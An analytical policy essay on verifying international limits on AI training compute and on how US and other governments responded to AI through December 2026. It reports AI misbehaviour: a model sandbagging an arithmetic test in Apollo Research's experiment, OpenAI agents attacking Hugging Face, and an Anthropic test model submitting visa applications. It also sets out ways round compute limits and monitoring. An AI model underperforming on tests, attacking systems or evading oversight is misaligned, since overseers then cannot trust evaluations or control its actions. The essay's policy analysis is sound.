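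Location checks were in limited commercial use by late 2026. On 30 November Nvidia said that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") would have to install its location tool. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about one for every 200 in Epoch's worldwide count. Nvidia will also inspect chips at customers' sites but has not announced a penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

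Congress was close to making such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track their advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The industry's trade association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track the chips. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the package.

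The bill is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. A treaty could use the same tools, but they show only where a chip is, and a chip in an approved building could still be training a prohibited model.

### Satellites and electricity meters

Inspectors can also look for the buildings. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Removing that heat takes an array of cooling towers or chillers that is unusually large for a building of only 2,000 square metres. An operator with a tenth as many chips can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips and their cooling fit in a 12-metre container.

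In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested whether software could find data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies can probably do better. But they also think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if someone tried to hide it, which nobody was doing in Clymer's sample.

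Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre's demand stays nearly flat day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also have flat demand, and American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States. Ansari found no published study of how often this method misclassifies other activity as AI training. Satellites can observe a site without anyone's permission, but getting electricity records requires the electricity company's help, which a cheating government could prevent.

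### Watching what known chips do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes checking that declared computing is what its owner claims from checking that there is no undeclared computing. Nuclear inspectors learned this difference in Iraq, where before 1991 they regularly checked the nuclear material that the government had declared while it ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same site.

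Ansari counts physical inspection of data centres among the methods that are ready to use. An inspector can count racks, follow cables and confirm that a machine is switched off, but cannot see whether a running machine is training a model or forecasting the weather. Software can often distinguish these uses by power consumption and network traffic. In cooperative tests it identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people disguising their work. Even 95% accuracy may be too low. If 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs were secret training runs and the software erred 5% of the time in each direction, it would flag 95 of them along with 495 legitimate jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

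Inspectors could learn more by rerunning part of the training. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals and record the data used between them. An inspector would pick some intervals at random, rerun the training for each and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. An inspector who checked 30 intervals would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing every false one if the developer had falsified a tenth of them, and a 74% chance if the developer had falsified only a hundredth. Nobody has yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure, and the method cannot detect a training run that the developer never declared.

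A chip could also count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and software can access them. More secure designs would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything going in and out of the chip, with a mechanism that disables the chip if somebody opens the case. Ansari cites estimates that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take about four more years for enough of it to come into use. If they started in January 2027, the hardware would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

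Baker and colleagues suggest attaching devices to existing chips instead, such as power sensors or taps that copy the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data entering and leaving a cluster. The record would be raw evidence of how someone had used the chips, but an inspector would still have to work out whether that use was allowed. These proposals need much more development and testing.

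*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), judged that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. The report deliberately made difficult assumptions, including rapid gains in efficiency and military users with secrets to protect. In one of its schemes, a data centre that both sides have checked would test a model or a training record without showing it to either government. The estimate is reasonable, but the five years begin only when governments start to make a serious effort.

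Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments can often make up for missing technology with more intrusive access. If nobody can build a trustworthy device for counting computation, for example, inspectors can live at the site. The simplest case is a data centre that has to stay switched off, because an inspector can confirm without reading any code that it draws no power. At known sites, a complete halt would therefore be easier to verify than a cap, but much harder to agree on, because the owner would also lose every use of the chips that a cap would permit.

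Intrusive access raises a problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan, because an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also learn a company's methods or an army's secrets. Most of the devices that would protect such secrets do not exist yet.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Employees would easily notice some violations that satellites could not detect. An OpenAI team noticed messages between agents in May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

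Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow outside evaluators to be embedded in their companies. Such an evaluator could notice a training run missing from the official list or a warning that managers had ignored, but would see only what the company's systems and staff made available. METR and Redwood's study of the July transcripts resembled a trial of this arrangement, but OpenAI chose the dates it covered. An evaluator whom the company can remove is also in a weaker position than a bank examiner, who has a legal right to be there.

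Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because they need no new technology. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. How well these programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. This assumes they decide independently, which is unlikely where the government punishes informers or where everybody believes the project is keeping the country safe. AI could also reduce the number of people who need to know, if it does more of the work of training its successors.

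### What a test of the model can prove

A government could test the model instead of the chips, for instance by asking it to break into a practice network or plan a laboratory procedure. A model that succeeds has the ability, but a failed test is weak evidence that a model is safe. The testers may have prompted it badly or given it the wrong tools, and it may do better later if somebody retrains it or lets it work for longer.

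A model may also deliberately do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the evaluation group Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test along with a document suggesting that a high score would lead developers to remove the models' arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% without that incentive to do badly. The setting was artificial, and stronger models may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a test score can understate what a model can do.

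Regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen, which fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls only while the test lasted. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Regulators could similarly monitor AI models in everyday use, where there are fewer signs of a test. But this would help only after release, and a limit on dangerous abilities is supposed to work before then. Unlike Volkswagen, which knew what it had done, an AI developer might also honestly report a low score without knowing that the model had deliberately performed below its ability.

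Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broad tests to update the limit on compute. They would not use tests of dangerous abilities to trigger a pause, because testers look only for dangers they have already imagined. If a new model matched an older one's scores on the broad tests after a third as much training, their expert panel could lower the limit accordingly. The panel would need honest results, but a developer that wanted a high limit would have a reason to hide its most efficient methods.

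### Getting round a compute limit

More efficient training is the most serious problem for any limit on compute. If a given ability needs a third as much compute each year, one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. This rate is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, which works out to a factor of about 2.8 a year. Today, a site with 10,000 H100s could train the model in 29 days, and satellites could probably find it. In two years, a site with 1,000 H100s could train it in 32 days, and that site would probably be too small for satellites to find.

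Governments could try to slow this by restricting research into better methods, but such research can take far fewer chips than the final training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a violator might develop a method in a small secret data centre and then use it in a large declared one. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in declared training runs, but this would not reveal methods used only in secret.

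A limit on training also leaves out the computation a finished model uses when it runs. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs two operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, it produces. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a thousand-token answer. If it first works through a million tokens of reasoning, it uses about a thousand times as much computation and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also models in use. A limit on the number of chips would cover both training and use, but it would affect many more ordinary customers.

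Ansari describes other loopholes. A developer can start with a model trained below the limit and enlarge it later, or train a small model to imitate a large one. A regulator who counted only the small model's training would miss most of the computation behind its abilities.

Developers can also split training between sites. Four buildings with 2,500 chips each would have the same computing power as one site with 10,000 chips, but each would use only about 2.5 megawatts, well below the size that satellites can reliably identify. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Training a model that size on a trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. These runs do not prove that a frontier model could be trained the same way, but Harack and colleagues think a treaty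 should assume it could.

### How good the checks have to be

Limits on AI would be harder to check than limits on CFCs, which scientists could measure in the air, or rules on bank capital, which examiners could check in the books. AI training gives off only heat, which is the same whatever the chip is computing. FLOP could become an agreed measure like a capital ratio, but regulators would still need the right to see the records and some assurance that they were complete.

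Optimists can reply that the most dangerous training is still the easiest to see. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that frontier training is highly visible because it needs many thousands of advanced chips, though they add that this could change. A government could therefore start with a high limit, enforce it with satellites and inspectors, and improve the other methods before efficiency gains made them necessary.

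Arms control has also worked with imperfect checks. The 1972 missile agreement limited launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines but could not see the warheads inside a missile. Harack and colleagues point out that by the 1980s, new verification methods had made more ambitious deals possible, including the 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of missiles. Paul Nitze, who helped negotiate with the Soviet Union, said that a check was good enough if it could reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. By that standard, inspectors can ignore a container with a hundred chips as long as a hundred chips cannot do much harm.

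Several mediocre detection methods can also work well together. If satellites, whistleblowers and financial investigators each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret site within a year, and their failures were independent, the chance that all three would miss it would be one in eight.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging precedent. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for most of the next twenty years. A thousand-chip data centre is more like a germ laboratory, which is small and looks much like a vaccine laboratory, than like a missile silo. Nitze's standard is also harder to meet for AI, because a missile force takes years to build and a secret training run might take a month. Governments could probably enforce a ban on the very largest training runs with the methods they have now, but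 they could not yet enforce a limit near 10²⁴ FLOP against a determined state.

Researchers from China and the West have begun to work together on measuring compliance with limits on AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss ways to turn safety goals into claims that each country could check, and acknowledge that some methods are more developed than others. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

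## How states have responded to AI, and how fast

Governments have set very few limits on AI, so they have largely avoided the problem of measuring compliance with them. Between 2021 and December 2026, they mostly asked developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report accidents. These requests were sometimes legally binding and often voluntary. Most of these responses have a clear date and an identifiable trigger, so they can be timed and compared with the historical cases.

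### The first rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service at the end of March 2023 over OpenAI's use of personal data. It could act within four months because it already had the power under European privacy law. It let ChatGPT return about four weeks after the block, once OpenAI had made some changes. China's binding rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. Chinese regulators mainly wanted to control the content chatbots produced for the public, and they could build on recent rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

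President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, 11 months after the launch of ChatGPT. It made developers report their largest training runs. A president can cancel an executive order without Congress, and Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

The European Union took much longer but produced a law that is harder to undo. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The draft sorted AI systems by use, placed the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on those models that autumn, partly to protect their own start-ups, and negotiators reached a deal in December. The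 Act entered into force in August 2024, and developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025. In August 2026, five years and three months after its proposal, the Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

By then the EU had postponed the high-risk duties, most of which would have applied from the same month. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, when the technical standards were late and companies were complaining about the cost. The change became law in July 2026 and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. It took about eight months to pass, compared with more than three years for the Act itself.

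### American states and the federal government

California acted before Congress. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a lighter law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. In December 2025 New York adopted a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

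These were two of many. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many dealt with narrower problems than catastrophe, such as deepfakes.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)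 reports that it then died in the state Senate. Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator. He told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", which is why he opposes a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws.

Companies can fairly complain about fifty sets of state rules, which cost small firms more than large ones. That complaint would be a stronger argument for overriding state law if there were a federal law to replace it, but there was still no comprehensive one on 2 December 2026 (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

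### The White House in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. This changed the debate inside the Trump administration, where some officials began to talk of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. Trump was due to sign an order on advanced models on 21 May, with technology executives invited to watch. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), he cancelled the signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the order overnight. Trump told reporters that he would not put the American lead over China at risk (Magnolia Tribune, *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, 2026).

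He signed a very similar order on 2 June. Developers may now choose to show the government a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) treats the cut as a compromise between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation. The National Security Agency decides which models the order covers. The order also rules out any compulsory licence, so the comparison with medicines no longer holds.

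Ten days later the same administration imposed binding export controls on Anthropic, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days. The order came the same week Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Amazon and other companies had warned officials that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic called the weakness narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written explanation, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). So the government can restrain a developer within days when it has a suitable law and wants to use it, but a decision made that quickly may rest on little evidence.

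Hugging Face announced the intrusion by OpenAI's agents on 16 July. The main federal response was the White House accord on internal controls and audits, which six companies signed 75 days later, on 29 September. Trump has called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

Members of Congress reacted sooner. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day.

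However, the department could probably not have used this power against the attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing, but the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsors could fix this with a few words. They wrote the text within days of the news, and the gap shows the risk of legislating that quickly. The bill was still in committee on 26 November.

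A second bill from the same day, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and incident reports from anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The original version would also have overridden state rules on the same subjects. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws and wants to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that she may have to go ahead without her Republican partner.

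### A task force and an election

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and he has ordered federal agencies to use it.) The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities. At its first meeting it commissioned a study from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

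The force is also building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and other failures. That would be a real improvement, given how long OpenAI took to notice what its own agents were doing. But the charter leaves companies as the main managers of the risk, and the force can extend its own deadline, as Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports. If the report is on time, it will come 211 days after Hugging Face's announcement. Roosevelt's Uranium Committee also met within days after he heard the case for it, but it then gave out small grants for nearly two years.

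Other departments have followed with their own units. The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) summarises its founding memorandum, which covers misuse of AI by foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters but barely addresses a developer losing control of its own model. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and kept the office's existing programmes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

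The midterm elections of 3 November may matter more. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Those answers could reflect fear of the technology or anger about things such as electricity bills, so it is hard to know what voters wanted. Incoming Democratic chairs have promised investigations, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to examine AI failures as they happen.

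Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump can veto whatever they pass until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need roughly 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A binding federal law therefore requires either Trump or enough Republicans in Congress to change their minds, which another incident could cause.

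### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to open a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The closest precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It was meant to prevent misunderstandings and did not limit either side's missiles.

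When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Their agreement to keep people involved in military decisions was broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had barred Chinese developers from renting restricted chips abroad. It acted 18 days after *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset. The timing suggests the report prompted the rule, but Commerce had known about Megaspeed for at least a year, so the report may only have removed the department's reasons for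 waiting.

### The lags compared

In the table, response lag is the time from a warning or trigger to a decision. For the atomic bomb, the lag ends in December 1941, when the United States entered the war and funding for bomb research rose sharply.

| Trigger | Response | Response lag | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Einstein's letter, August 1939 | Serious American bomb effort, December 1941 | 28 months | Yes |
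| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | End of civilian car production, February 1942 | 2 months | Yes |
| First paper on CFCs and ozone, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years | Yes |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two IAEA conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | Yes, but undemanding |
| Lehman's failure, 15 September 2008 | Rescue law, 3 October 2008 | 18 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Chinese rules on generative AI, August 2023 | 8½ months | Yes |
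| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 11 months | Partly, until January 2025 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | California's law on frontier AI, September 2025 | 34 months | Yes |
| European Commission's proposal, April 2021 | EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | Yes |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Trump's order on early access, June 2026 | About 2 months | No |
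| Fable 5, June 2026 | Export controls on Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Less than a week | Yes, for 18 days |
| Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July 2026 | White House accord, 29 September 2026 | 75 days | No |

Governments have not been slow to respond to AI, but the quickest American responses were either voluntary or restrictions on foreigners. Both the June order to Anthropic and the November rule on chips used export-control law, which allows officials to act without Congress and a president to describe restrictions as competition with China. No comparable law covers an American company that trains a dangerous model for American customers.

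Much also depends on the starting date. Many leading AI scientists signed a public warning of extinction in May 2023. If that warning was AI's equivalent of Einstein's letter, then by December 2026 the United States had gone 42 months without a binding federal limit on training, slightly longer than Roosevelt took after the letter to give final approval to build the bomb. An optimist could answer that July 2026 is a fairer starting date, because far more evidence existed after it than the signatories offered in 2023.

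### How much AI changes during a delay

A delay matters more if the technology is changing quickly. METR measures the change by the "time horizon" of AI models. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, although the model itself may need only minutes. To estimate the horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

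GPT-4 was released in March 2023, three months before the European Parliament added its rules for such models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at about 3.5 minutes. By the time the Commission could enforce the rules, METR had measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos, more than 270 times as long.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both put the recent pace at about four months. If a trend of this kind continues, the growth during a delay is:

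Growth factor = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The United States took 28 months over the bomb. If a government took as long over AI, the time horizon of AI models would double four times in that period at one doubling every seven months, or seven times at one every four months. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Four doublings (a 16-fold increase) would raise that to 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Seven doublings (a 128-fold increase) would raise it to 1,536 hours, or about nine months of full-time work.

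| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 days (Hugging Face to the accord) | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 11 months (ChatGPT to Biden's order) | 6.7 times | 3 times |
| 28 months (Einstein's letter to December 1941) | 128 times | 16 times |

The trend may well not last that long. If the horizon doubled every four months for 13 years, the time it took to reach the Montreal Protocol, it would double 39 times, from 12 hours to more than 3 billion years of full-time human work, so the trend must slow at some point. Developers have sustained it partly by spending far more on computing each year, and they will eventually run short of money, chips or electricity. Toby Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027. But progress could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. METR considers measurements above 16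 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Its tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and a definite test of success.

Even if the trend holds, a horizon 128 times as long does not make a model 128 times as dangerous. Suppose breaking into a certain hospital's network takes a skilled person 40 hours. Raising the horizon from one hour to eight would hardly affect the hospital's risk, but raising it from 20 hours to 80 might matter a great deal. Growth beyond a few hundred hours would add little more risk. Danger also depends on who has access to the model and how quickly defenders use it to repair their systems.

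A 50% success rate can also be far from reliable. Ord has suggested that agents may fail at a roughly constant rate per unit of time a task would take a human. If so, a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. This failure rate may not stop an attacker who can run a thousand copies and needs only one to succeed, but it would hamper a plan that fails at the first mistake.

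### What the United States is mobilizing for

The White House headlined its *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." Clayton has made the same case for his task force, telling *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" and arguing that being first would help the country deal with the dangers.

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put at the top of its annual recommendations "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give the project its highest procurement priority. Critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, objected that the commission offered little evidence that China was racing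 to build AGI. The Manhattan Project began with a similar belief, that Germany was racing to build an atomic bomb. Congress has not created the programme, but in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

The nearest thing to a wartime mobilization for AI so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Fifteen federal agencies work with companies, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The laboratories are to combine their supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training models and automating experiments. The mission aims to speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials, and does not put frontier developers under government control.

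Genesis also has far less money than the Manhattan Project had. The order provided no funding, and the Department of Energy's first large announcement, in December 2025, was for just over $320 million. The Manhattan Project spent 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, and the same share today would be roughly $120 billion. Four companies planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, more than 2,000 times the Genesis announcement. The mobilization to build AI is well under way, but private investors are paying for nearly all of it. The federal government is helping by speeding up permits for data centres, promoting exports of American technology and opposing state AI laws.

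In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She compares who makes the decisions in each case. An American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the heads of AI companies make decisions, largely on their own, that could eventually harm millions of people. The harm from AI would come later, though, when other people misuse a released model. She finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving individuals so much power. She thinks the government needs time and space to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, and a crash programme to develop it first would use up that time.

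### Would a government project be safer?

The first argument for a single national project is that having fewer developers lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose five American companies each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a catastrophic model. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single project with the same chance. A single project would also end the race between American companies, so if it had a comfortable lead, it could stop for six months to solve a safety problem without losing to a domestic competitor. Intelligence agencies could help guard its models' weights, which Aschenbrenner considers essential because he doubts that start-ups can keep out Chinese spies.

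That calculation assumes the government would be as careful as an average company, but in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use the model. A secret project would also lose most of the outside checks that worked in 2026. That year, one company's announcement led another to review its own tests, and independent researchers corrected OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked. Nobody outside the Manhattan Project could check its physicists' calculation that the bomb would not ignite the air.

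The United States might also lose its lead if it announced a crash programme, because China would have good reason to start its own. If a 12-month lead shrank to four months, there would be no room for a six-month pause. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further, arguing that a rival would sabotage such a project rather than accept permanent inferiority. Its huge data centres would be hard to hide and easy to attack. In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude that centralizing development would be a mistake. They are unsure how it would affect the race with China, and worry mainly that it would concentrate power.

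The disagreement is largely about what a government would do with a lead. A president who wanted to use it for safety work might make a national project safer than five competing companies. The present administration says it wants the lead in order to win, and the officials running the Super Intelligence Force have so far left safety mainly to the companies.

### Aschenbrenner's forecasts so far

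Aschenbrenner predicted in his June 2024 essays that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and that officials would begin to ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The US–China commission recommended one only five months later. After July 2026, many members of Congress could fairly be described as sombre, but the White House hardly could.

He was partly right about the triggers. He expected a frightening demonstration, for example of a bioweapon, and the Hugging Face attack was one, although it involved hacking. He also expected the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories. The Megaspeed affair involved chips rather than a laboratory, and the US government responded by tightening export controls. It did not take over the developers after either event.

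His central forecast, a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, is not yet due, but as of December 2026 several parts of it look unlikely. The leading laboratories show no sign of merging, and Anthropic has just gone public while fighting the Pentagon in court. Private investors are on course to supply the trillions of dollars he expected from Congress, and the new Congress is more interested in investigating AI companies than in funding them.

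The government was active in 2026, but his forecast did not require it to be, because he predicted that it would look inactive until shortly before it acted. The forecast will have failed if there is still no such project at the end of 2028.
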